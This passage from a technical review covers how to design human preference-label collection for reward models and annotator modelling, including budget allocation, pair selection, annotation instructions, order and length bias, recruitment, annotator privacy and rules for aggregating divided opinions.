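A developer may want individual predictions only as a step towards the majority label. Sarumi and colleagues therefore also compared the most common predicted label for each item with the annotators' actual majority label. On three of the seven corpora, and for five of the six emotions in GoEmotions, the model that best predicted individual labels was not the best at predicting the majority label.

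The contrast between individual and majority labels is sharpest on HS-Brexit, where the model with the user token scored 9.0 points higher than the text-only model on individual labels but 0.5 points lower on majority labels (72.2 against 72.7). Three of the dataset's six annotators were Muslim immigrants in the UK, and the other three had a Western background. On ArMIS, the text-only model scored 65.3 on majority labels and the best annotator model scored 63.6.

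This can happen because the predicted majority label can be right even when the predictions for people in the minority are wrong. If five of six annotators call a tweet acceptable, a model that predicts "acceptable" for all six gets the majority label right but is wrong about the sixth person. A better model of that person can't improve the majority prediction on that tweet, and it could make other predictions worse. A collector who only needs majority labels therefore shouldn't assume that paying for long individual histories will improve the majority predictions.

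### Comparing two models

Evaluators usually want an average, such as how often people prefer model A to model B. Suppose N prompts, J annotators and B labels make up a balanced design. The variance of the estimated win rate is then

V(item) / N + V(person) / J + V(rest) / B,

where V(rest) covers individual tastes for particular items and changes from one occasion to another. The number of labels per item doesn't appear. For a fixed B, collecting more labels per item only makes N smaller, which increases the variance.

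For example, suppose the two models are evenly matched overall, so a single choice has a variance of 0.25. A wins 70% of the time on half the prompts and 30% on the other half, so V(item) is 0.04. Half the annotators choose A 60% of the time and the other half 40%, so V(person) is 0.01. The remaining 0.20 is V(rest).

| Prompts | Labels per prompt | Annotators | Labels per annotator | 95% margin of error for the win rate |
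| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 1 | 300 | 10 | 2.1 points |
| 600 | 5 | 300 | 10 | 2.5 points |
| 3,000 | 1 | 15 | 200 | 5.4 points |
| 600 | 5 | 15 | 200 | 5.5 points |

In this example, the margin of error more than doubles when 15 annotators replace 300, but hardly changes when the number of prompts is cut to a fifth. Collecting many labels from each annotator helps when modelling individual annotators, but is a poor use of the budget for someone comparing two models.

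Real evaluations support spreading labels over more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating n documents once consistently gave more stable rankings of the systems than rating half as many documents twice.

How large B must be depends mainly on how close the models are. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses the standard formula

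n ≈ 2.63 / δ²,

where δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, and ties don't count. The 2.63 is (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.25. It gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A model that wins 56% of the time needs about 731 judgments, and one that wins 53% needs about 2,900, nearly the whole budget in the example.

Among pairs of models with at least 200 judgments on Chatbot Arena, 17.6% had a win rate within ten points of even. Lee writes that this means at least 500 judgments are needed, but the formula gives 263 for a gap of ten points and 500 for a gap of about seven. Lee also proves that when all types of prompt are similarly informative, no allocation among types does substantially better than sampling them in proportion. Screening for the most informative types helps only when a few of them account for most of the difference.

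Lee's formula treats judgments as independent, which they aren't if the same person makes many of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of this assumption. They repeatedly drew items and labels from real corpora to simulate a human reference and two models, then replaced some of one model's labels at random. They looked for the smallest budget at which a test reliably identified the model whose labels were unchanged.

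One of their corpora, Toxicity, contains social media comments that annotators judged in batches of 20. When the simulation ignored who gave which label, 500 labels were enough to compare the models' accuracy. When it kept each batch's annotators together, the comparison required 2,500. The required number also rose fivefold on three of the other seven measures, and by a factor of two or two and a half on the rest. On DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 annotators rated for safety, following annotators across items made the tests less certain but left the required budget unchanged on seven of the eight measures.

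The size of the increase therefore depends on the corpus. Toxicity also has only about five labels per comment, so a simulation with 40 labels per comment has to count the same people many times. But the direction of the increase agrees with the formula above, and an evaluator can't make the correction without annotator identifiers. Pandita, Welty and colleagues recommend that creators of evaluation corpora consider more annotators per item, although in their own results for accuracy on Toxicity, one label per comment remained best.

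### Measuring how people divide

More labels per item become worthwhile when the goal is to match the spread of opinion. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) ran simulations fitted to five sets of labels. They compared two simulated models, one that drew its answers from the same distribution as the annotators and one that mixed in 30% noise. They looked for the smallest budget needed to tell the models apart and the number of labels per item that gave the clearest result within that budget.

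Each model was scored on accuracy and total variation. Accuracy compares the model's most common answer with the annotators' most common answer. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between the model's and the annotators' shares for each answer. If annotators split 70–30 and a model splits 50–50, the total variation is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

| Labels | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: labels per item |
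| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensive language) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

The best design for accuracy used one or two labels per item in four of the five cases, while the best design for total variation used 40 to 240.

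Copying the larger numbers directly would be a mistake because they leave so few items. A budget of 1,000 with 120 labels per item covers eight items, and a budget of 250 with 240 per item covers one. The simulation can work with so few because the worse model has the same amount of noise on every item. A real model might be worse only at code or medical advice, and eight prompts could miss that. The best number of labels per item for total variation also fell to between one and eight when Pandita, Korn and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value. They acknowledge that they haven't checked the results on newly collected labels.

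The earlier simulations by Homan and colleagues explain why the best way to divide the budget depends on the measure. Suppose one model's error on an item is 0.10 and the other's is 0.12. If new annotators change the first error to 0.11, the average error changes but the first model still wins the item. New items therefore help more when counting wins, while extra labels per item help more when measuring average error, because they steady the score on each item. With 1,000 items, Homan and colleagues needed at least 25 labels per item, or 25,000 in total, to find a significant difference in average error. That is far above the budgets in the table, partly because the required number depends on how much worse the simulated model is.

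Training on the spread of opinion follows a similar pattern. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used a corpus in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and trained a model on the share of people who gave each answer, estimated from 3 to 100 labels per item. About 10 labels per item achieved 87–95% of the possible improvement in the match between predicted and human shares. Identifying which items divided people took 20 to 50 labels per item.

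Kohli used all 2,179 training items throughout, so moving from 10 to 50 labels per item raised the total from about 22,000 labels to 109,000. The experiment shows when extra labels per item stop helping, but not whether spending the same money on new items would have helped more.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used a simulation with a fixed budget to compare spreading labels over many items with concentrating them on a few. The task was to predict how a panel of annotators would label emotions in conversations. On three corpora, a second extra label on an item improved the predictions only about a third as much as the first. Spreading the budget did better in all 15 comparisons, 14 of them significantly. The paper limits these findings to its corpora and to the goal of covering many panels, but they suggest that studying disagreement doesn't always require a small, densely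 labelled set.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Collectors who train reward models can generate far more pairs than people can label, so they also have to choose among them. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested whether to choose pairs with a small or a large predicted reward gap. They used direct preference optimization, in which the language model itself implies a reward. Leaving out a constant factor, the predicted gap between responses A and B is

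log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B)),

where π is the probability of a response under the current model and π₀ its probability before preference training. If training has tripled the probability of A and doubled that of B, the gap is log 3 − log 2 = 0.41. If it has doubled both, the gap is 0, which suggests that the model has not yet learned to tell them apart.

The researchers used a version of Llama 3 8B to generate eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, which gave 28 possible pairs per prompt. Labelling the pair with the smallest gap produced a better model than labelling a random pair, and labelling the pair with the largest gap produced a worse one. The order was the same when they drew one random pair per prompt and chose which prompts to label by the size of the gap. In that test, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps to the other 15,000 made the model significantly worse.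 Over several rounds of training, labelling pairs with small gaps kept improving the model, while labelling random pairs helped little or not at all. Spending more of the budget in the early rounds worked better.

The main weakness is that the labels came from a reward model, PairRM, rather than from people. PairRM can pick a winner however similar two responses are. People choosing between nearly equal responses may pick arbitrarily or follow a habit, such as favouring the longer one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even arbitrary choices are informative. A label's information about the true gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response is preferred. This is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.10 for a gap of two points. But this assumes that annotators have no such habit. If they do, a corpus with many close pairs could teach the reward model that habit.

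A small predicted gap may also mean that the current model has misjudged a pair of responses that people don't find equal, and a human label is especially valuable for such a pair. Yang and colleagues found that the model's own ranking agreed with PairRM on about 54–55% of the small-gap pairs, compared with 61–63% of the large-gap ones. With human annotators, a second label on some of the small-gap pairs would help separate the model's mistakes from real near-ties.

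Choosing pairs only by the size of the gap can still produce many that give the same information. For example, once a batch has several pairs that differ mainly in length, another such pair adds little. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses D-optimal design, a statistical method that picks a set of comparisons that together narrow down the model's parameters as much as possible. On harmlessness data, this method gave better and more stable reward models than the alternatives. Small batches also helped, since the system could update the reward model before choosing the next pairs. Retraining on 10,000 labels took a few minutes because the reward model was a small network using ready-made embeddings.

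The best way to choose pairs can also depend on the budget. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that the Borda–Copeland method gave stronger rankings than random pairs when labels were almost unlimited. Under a tight budget, the paper favours Swiss InfoGain, its own method for getting more information from each comparison.

These three studies address which pairs to label, not how many people should label each one. A collector who needs several kinds of evidence can mix designs. For example, 100 annotators could each label the same 10 pairs plus 20 pairs that no one else labels, for a total of 3,000 labels. Each shared pair would have 100 opinions, enough to estimate a 70–30 split to within 9 points, and the shared pairs would put the annotators' reliabilities on a common scale. The other 2,000 pairs would add variety for training a reward model. With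 only 30 labels from each person, though, the corpus would still be poor for learning individual tastes.

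## How prompts, responses, instructions and recruitment shape the labels

Before anyone judges a pair of responses, the collector decides who writes the prompts, which models answer them, what to tell the annotators and whom to recruit. These choices affect how often annotators disagree and what they disagree about, so two corpora with the same number of labels and annotators can support different conclusions.

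### Who writes the prompts

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of Community Alignment, one of the corpora that Eldagla and colleagues used. Llama 3.3 70B drafted 1,146 of the prompts in English and professionals translated them, while the annotators wrote the rest. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people differ over the same request. The annotators' own prompts are closer to real use, but they make it hard to separate a person's taste from the subjects they ask about.

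The two sources also cover different subjects. The team told Llama to avoid politics, health and several other sensitive topics, but told annotators to raise something that mattered to them, such as religion or politics. Political disagreements therefore probably appear mostly in prompts that only one person judged, so annotators can't be compared directly on them. For the shared prompts, the team favoured uses on which an earlier survey had found the most varied preferences, so people may disagree about them more than about ordinary requests.

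Lambert asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the responses, since they may favour one that flatters them. Having someone else judge is impractical in a live conversation, because the next turn depends on the choice. In PRISM, every later response came from the model the annotator preferred in the first turn. Two people who open with the same prompt may therefore be judging different models from the second turn on.

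### Which models write the responses

A label can reveal a preference only if the responses differ in the relevant way. Suppose an annotator's score gap for a pair is

g = w₁ × (difference in detail) + w₂ × (difference in religious content).

If no pair in the corpus differs in religious content, w₂ never affects a label, so it can't be estimated however many labels are collected. Someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss may want a reply that affirms their faith, but the corpus won't show this if every model offers secular comfort.

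To find out how common this problem is, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts, and the team had curated three of the four to express different values. One scale of values ran from traditional to secular-rational, and another from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Participants' choices varied widely along both, but the English responses of 21 language models were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of the participants' scores.

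Sampling the same model four times often leaves out traditional or survival values. On average across models, only 15% of such sets contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. In the other 85% of sets, annotators could not choose a traditional response even if they would have preferred one. Asking for all four responses at once, and telling the model that they should "represent diverse values", raised the shares to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

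To test how this affects training, the team prepared three sets of responses to PRISM's prompts. A GPT-4o judge picked the response closer to a given value, the team trained language models on those choices, and the same judge compared each trained model with the original. The table shows win rates for Llama 3.1 8B trained with direct preference optimization. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Value to learn | One model, sampled separately | PRISM's own responses, from 21 models | One model, asked for varied responses |
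| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The varied responses beat PRISM's own in 31 of 32 comparisons across four training methods, two model sizes and four values. Using 21 models added little variety because the models resemble one another.

The judge applied only one value at a time to every pair, which real annotators don't do. The experiment therefore shows that a corpus needs varied responses, but not that they are enough. Community Alignment has varied responses, yet Eldagla and colleagues found almost no benefit from modelling its annotators individually. Its responses also differ from one another more than a chatbot's usual replies do, so the corpus is a poor guide to how often people disagree about those replies.

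### When the trained model no longer writes like the corpus

Labels also become less useful as the model being trained changes. Lambert recommends collecting labels on responses from the current family of models (on-policy data), because each model has its own writing patterns. Vendors typically deliver labels in weekly batches, and Meta collected labels for Llama 2 in 14 stages so that later labels could cover newer versions of the model.

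*RewardBench 2* (2025) gives evidence that this match matters. It used a range of reward models to train a language model, and those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on its benchmark produced similarly good results. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the language model started from different base models or were trained on different prompts.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) varied which model wrote the response pairs used to train a reward model, then used the reward model to train Qwen3 8B. The trained model's win rate was 26.8% when the pairs came from Qwen3 8B itself, 22.4% when they came from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 30.7% when they came from both. Using both didn't improve results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, so *Chasing the Tail* suggests that the extra pairs may have taught features that merely appeal to the judge. GPT-4.1 both labelled the pairs and judged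 the results, so the experiment provides little evidence about human labels.

Annotator models may become outdated in the same way. If someone labelled short replies from older models, the preferences estimated from those labels may not predict how they would choose between two long, polished answers.

### Keeping only pairs that are far apart

Collectors can also discard pairs after labelling. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that close pairs harm training. Suppose a share p of annotators would choose response A. With many labels, the average loss on the pair would be

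−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g).

If a corpus has a single label for A, the loss is −log σ(g) instead. The two losses differ by (1 − p) × |g|. Lin and colleagues conclude that the error is smallest when p is high and similar across pairs.

That conclusion holds only if p and g are independent, but the paper estimates p as σ(g). With that estimate, the error is 0 for a gap of 0, peaks at about 0.28 for a gap of 1.3 and falls to 0.14 for a gap of 3. The closest pairs therefore have very small errors too, so only the experiments can support dropping them.

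In those experiments, the team trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, kept the pairs with the largest gaps and trained a new reward model on them. GPT-4 then compared the resulting language model's answers with the corpus's chosen responses. The last column gives the share of pairs the gap filter kept.

| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with large gaps | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
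| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Each subset is the best of several sizes, judged by the same win rates in the table, so the gains are probably somewhat too large. A random 60% of the pairs also beat the full corpus by 4.5 points for Mistral, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs. But the large-gap subsets beat random ones at nearly every size tested. Performance generally fell when Lin and colleagues kept less than about half of the pairs, and they suggest that the reward model then learned an oversimplified preference.

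*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that reward models gain more from HH-RLHF's robust preferences than from its ambiguous ones. But when a machine labelled new pairs, Yang and colleagues found that their model learned most from the pairs with the smallest gaps. These results are compatible if close pairs are informative when the labels are consistent but mostly add noise when each has a single human label.

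Dropping pairs with close reward-model scores probably doesn't remove most of the pairs that annotators disagree on. Lin and colleagues couldn't check this because HH-RLHF doesn't have several labels per pair. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that single-score reward models treat pairs that divide annotators like pairs that annotators agree on, so a filter based on these scores would mostly remove near-ties and leave the divided pairs in the corpus, each with a label from one side. The filter also ignores the sign of the score gap, so it keeps labels that the reward model strongly contradicts. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 reversed these labels most often.

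A filter based on the annotators' own labels removes contested pairs. The two filters that raised kappa in HelpSteer2-Preference removed 10% and 22% of Wang and colleagues' pairs. The second filter dropped a pair if, for example, two annotators slightly preferred the first response and one slightly preferred the second.

### Instructions that invite or suppress opinion

Two annotators can also disagree because they are answering different questions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive instructions, which ask for the annotator's own opinion, from prescriptive ones, which ask the annotator to apply a stated rule. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups, and everyone judged whether the same 200 tweets were hateful.

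| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply, but a short definition did not. Röttger and colleagues suggest that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. The figures imply chance agreement of 67% in the opinion group and 71% in the group with detailed guidelines, so how often people chose each label does not fully explain the difference in kappa.

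When annotators follow a detailed rule, high agreement shows that they applied it consistently, but the rule may still be wrong. The rule also affects what an annotator model can learn. A departure from it is probably a mistake or a gap in the rule, so it makes sense to estimate error rates. If the collector asks for opinions instead, the same departure may be a sincere view. Röttger and colleagues warn that a corpus serves neither purpose well if its collector doesn't choose between enforcing a rule and asking for opinions.

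Community Alignment asked annotators for their opinions and told them to ignore what the company might value. But annotators for commercial preference corpora often get intricate instructions, according to Lambert. A personalised model trained on such a corpus may mostly learn how each annotator interprets the instructions. Nobody seems to have run the tweet experiment on preference pairs. A rule about tone or length would be harder to write for them than one about hate speech was for tweets.

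### Choices, grades and separate ratings

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated each response before choosing between them, so the two formats can be compared directly. The preferences, averaged over annotators, correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. On RewardBench, a model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, just above the best model trained only on the choices (92.7). Training the ratings model further on the choices, weighted by strength of preference, raised the score to 93.7. Wang and colleagues therefore found little reason to prefer either format, but a small benefit from collecting both.

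The correlation of 0.90 probably overstates how interchangeable the formats are. The annotators had just rated both responses when they compared them, and may have wanted to be consistent. Averaging also removes much of the individual variation.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, with two students per pair. Each student rated single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs. The correlation between a student's preferences and the differences in their ratings was only 0.55. The two formats led to the same choice 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a choice.

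The pairs on which annotators disagreed most also changed with the format. The overlap between the two sets of pairs was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things, even though overall agreement was similar.

The students never repeated a task in the same format, so some of the changes may simply have come from answering on a different occasion rather than from the format. Students agreed with their own choices in the other format (kappa 0.50) more than with another student's choices in the same format (0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons). With only two labels per item, one careless answer can also make an item look ambiguous in one task but not the other. To separate these explanations, a study would need to have the same students repeat the task in each format.

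If a collector uses two ratings per response to flag contested pairs, many of those pairs will no longer look contested when the same people compare the responses directly. Xu and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of feedback, partly because direct comparisons tend to favour assertive responses.

### Order and length

Annotators may also lean towards the response in a particular position. One can model this by adding a term b to the score gap g in favour of the second response:

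P(second response preferred) = σ(g + b).

With b = 0.4, someone chooses the second of two equally good responses 60% of the time. If the second response is three points ahead, b raises the probability of choosing it only from 95% to 97%. Order should therefore matter most when the responses are close in quality, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports for language model judges.

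The evidence suggests that response order has a small effect on people's choices. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The helpfulness ratings also favoured the second response, so stronger models may have written it more often. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose the first response more often, by 43% to 37%, but they also rated it higher when they saw it alone, so quality probably explains the difference. In the data used by *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order was random, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time.

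Language models did worse on the same data. All three models tested favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that a model agreed with people 63.0% of the time when the response they had chosen came first, and 69.3% when it was moved to second. A pipeline that relies on machine labels should therefore have each pair judged in both orders.

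Shuffling the responses removes order effects from the average, but not from an individual annotator's record. If one annotator favours the response on the left and another favours the one on the right, the group can still choose each side half the time. An annotator model can estimate a separate position bias b for each person, but only if the corpus records the order in which they saw the responses.

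Shuffling the order of responses can't remove a bias towards length, because the longer response is longer in either position. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which used language model judges, the longer response won 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons. This effect is mild, and some of it may be justified, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. To measure the bias in people, a collector could pad an answer without adding information and see how often annotators prefer the padded version.

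### Who the annotators are

If a reward model learns the habits of the people who trained it, it should do worse on labels from other people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, tested this by dividing its annotators into five groups, training on four and evaluating on the fifth. The two reported accuracies, 72.4% and 69.6%, differ by less than three points. The model probably did slightly worse on the new annotators, although the appendix appears to swap the two figures.

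All five groups came from the same pool, so the test shows only that the model worked for similar people. In later tests with broader pools, the shared models of Eldagla and colleagues and of *PEBS* predicted about two-thirds of the labels from new annotators in Community Alignment and PRISM. On Community Alignment, this was about as accurate as the full model was on annotators it had trained on. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's because the pairs differ in difficulty, but they suggest that a shared model loses little accuracy on new annotators from the same corpus.

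Testing a model on randomly held-out annotators can't show how well it serves groups that were never recruited. Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators came from a data-labelling vendor and were recruited separately from the 15,000 survey participants. All the annotators needed some English, even those who judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese, so people who speak no English are missing. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had asked for a mix of annotators that resembled each country's AI users, but they report that the actual mix differed significantly. They then built a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. A stricter test than OpenAI's would hold out a whole country, language or recruitment channel.

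Recruiting in more countries may add less variety than expected. In the survey, the two value dimensions explained little of the difference between countries, while people within each country varied a great deal. This finding covers only everyday prompts and those two dimensions, but it suggests that collectors also need to recruit a variety of people within each country.

Screening also affects which annotators remain. Community Alignment's attention tests offered one relevant response and three absurd ones, such as a recipe in reply to a request for a science essay. These tests catch people who don't read the responses, and they don't penalise unusual tastes. The team also removed annotators whose written explanations were repeatedly poor. The explanations had to be in English, so this check could exclude careful people who don't write English well. In all, the team removed more than 350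 people.

### What a corpus needs to record

To support annotator modelling, a corpus should record at least the following:

- a pseudonymous identifier for each annotator that stays the same across sessions
- every individual label before any averaging or filtering, including ties, skipped pairs and rejections of both responses
- the time of each label, or at least its place in the sequence, so that researchers can look for fatigue and changes of mind
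- the order of the responses on the screen, and any others shown beside them
- some pairs that the same annotator judged twice, marked as repeats
- the instructions in force at the time
- the model and settings that produced each response
- how each annotator was recruited, and their results on test questions

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, so researchers can't recover the reason for a label later. Storing that guideline with each label would help researchers tell whether annotators disagree because they read the rules differently or because their tastes differ.

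These records put annotators' privacy at risk. Suppose a corpus with 3,603 annotators published each person's country (of five), gender (of two), age band (of six) and education level (of four). There are 240 combinations of these traits, with an average of 15 people in each, and some would contain only one person. A stable identifier then connects that person to everything they wrote. Community Alignment told annotators to leave out names, addresses and other identifying details, but also encouraged them to discuss their work, religion, family and politics, which can identify someone even without a name.

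Collectors can reduce the risk of annotators being identified by publishing sequence numbers instead of exact times, grouping demographic answers more coarsely, and giving only approved researchers access to the prompts that annotators wrote. Each step also removes information that an annotator model could use. Annotator identifiers and individual labels matter most, because nobody can fit such a model without them.

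Few public corpora release both individual labels and annotator identifiers. Xu and colleagues write that the major public preference datasets have either one annotator per item or a single combined label. HelpSteer2 first published only average scores and later added the individual labels, with no annotator identifiers described. PRISM and Community Alignment do link labels to individuals, but Ghafouri and colleagues had to search PRISM for repeated judgments that had arisen by accident.

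Developers of leading models disclose even less. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found major developers almost entirely stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Lambert notes that vendors' default contracts often prohibit releasing the labels, so some developers may have no right to do so.

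## What annotator models change in trained models and in rankings

An annotator model can predict how each person would label a response, but developers still have to combine those predictions to produce a single chatbot, moderation rule or leaderboard for everyone. A personalised model partly avoids this problem by scoring responses differently for each user.

### Four ways to combine the same scores

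Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a day in Lisbon. Plan A is a walk up the steepest streets, plan B has playgrounds and short walks, and plan C is a step-free tour of museums. An annotator model correctly predicts how three groups would score the plans out of 10.

| Group | Share of annotators | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who walk easily | 55% | 7 | 6 | 5 |
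| Parents with small children | 30% | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Wheelchair users | 15% | 1 | 2 | 9 |

The next table applies four rules to these scores.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 55% | 30% | 15% | A |
| Mean score | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.3 | B |
| Score from the worst-off group | 1 | 2 | 4 | C |
| Mean score from a panel with equal seats for each group | 3.3 | 5.3 | 6.0 | C |

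The predictions are already perfect, so a better annotator model wouldn't help the developer choose. The panel's choice also depends on its members. A panel of 12 with six walkers, four parents and two wheelchair users picks plan B, and one with ten walkers picks plan A.

Some of these rules need more information than preference labels contain. If the developer adds 5 to each of the wheelchair users' scores, the scores become 6, 7 and 14. The Bradley-Terry model still predicts the same choices because it uses only differences between scores. But the worst-off scores are now 2, 6 and 4, so plan B wins. Subtracting each group's average score first would give all groups a common zero, and plan C would win again.

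The mean score avoids this problem because the extra 5 points raise all three plans equally. But it depends on the scale of each group's scores. Tripling the wheelchair users' scores would make plan C the winner, and the developer can rule out this rescaling from the labels only by assuming that all groups choose with the same amount of noise. Majority vote needs neither a common zero nor a common scale, but it ignores how strongly people prefer one plan to another.

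### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a classifier for toxic comments that lets its user decide how many seats on a jury go to annotators with particular characteristics. The system draws annotators from the corpus to fill the seats, predicts each one's rating and averages the ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median of their averages.

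Because the system models individuals, two jurors from the same group can disagree. It can also vary the jury by the comment's subject, for instance by seating religious annotators when the comment is about religion. Another tool finds the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse a decision.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. The share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times that in the original corpus, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on combined labels.

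The 14% shows that jury composition affects decisions, but not that the changed decisions were better. If a corpus has only a few non-binary annotators, a jury with many more non-binary seats relies heavily on their opinions.

A jury for preference labels would also need annotator models that capture differences between people. Personal weights added almost nothing for the annotators of Community Alignment, so juries drawn from such a model would probably reach much the same verdict regardless of which annotators were chosen.

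Some corpora lack the necessary information about annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports this problem in HateXplain, a corpus of hateful and offensive posts. The paper's experiments suggest that training on majority labels makes a classifier overconfident on posts that divide annotators. It only hypothesizes that the same is true of reward models, though Zhang, Wang and colleagues had already seen similar overconfidence on pairs that divide annotators.

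### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the worst-off rule to the training of language models. Their method first learns a separate reward function r_u for each group u. Nobody tells it who belongs to which group, so it uses the same kind of algorithm as Dawid and Skene, alternating between estimating the groups and refitting their rewards. It then looks for the language model π that maximises

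min over groups u of [average of r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The average is over the responses that π gives, and the KL term penalises π for moving away from the original model π₀.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward function must cost some groups something. Take a group whose share of the annotators is η. The gap between the best model for that group and the model trained on the single reward is at least proportional to

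ε (1 − η),

where ε measures how much further the group's preferences are from some other group's than anyone else's are. If ε were the same for both, the minimum loss for the wheelchair users would be 0.85 / 0.45, or 1.9 times that for the walkers. The paper calls this an impossibility result, but it is a lower bound on the loss, which could still be small in practice.

In one experiment, most simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. The paper reports that max-min training did better than existing methods on both GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter model. But the film test favours max-min training, since a review can be both positive and short.

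Groups with opposite tastes are harder to satisfy. Suppose careful annotators score a response r and a cluster of saboteurs scores it −r. The lower score is never above 0, so max-min training aims for responses that score 0 with both groups. A developer therefore needs to check that a cluster has a legitimate preference before giving it this much influence.

*MPO* (2025) relates the max-min rule to training on a weighted average of several rewards. The worst-off group's score is the lowest average that any weights summing to one can produce. *MPO* also says that both approaches have notable practical limitations.

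### Changing the annotators and the rule in real training runs

These rules matter only if they change how the trained model behaves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They then formed preference pairs from the ratings and trained seven open models on those pairs with direct preference optimization.

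They combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and had GPT-4o-mini score the trained models' responses from 0 to 1 for toxicity.

| Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating for each response | −0.158 |
| One person's rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

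Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between annotators is useful information. But averaging the ratings performed comparably to keeping them all, and averaging, like majority voting, leaves only one number per response. So the results are better evidence against majority voting than for keeping individual ratings.

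Majority voting was also a poor fit for this corpus, which has about three ratings per response. If people rated independently and used all five points on the scale equally often, all three ratings would differ 48% of the time. The researchers broke ties at random, which may be why majority voting did little better than choosing one person's rating.

The sets also differ in size. People disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 responses, so the unanimous set has only about 260. Its poor result could be due to a lack of data.

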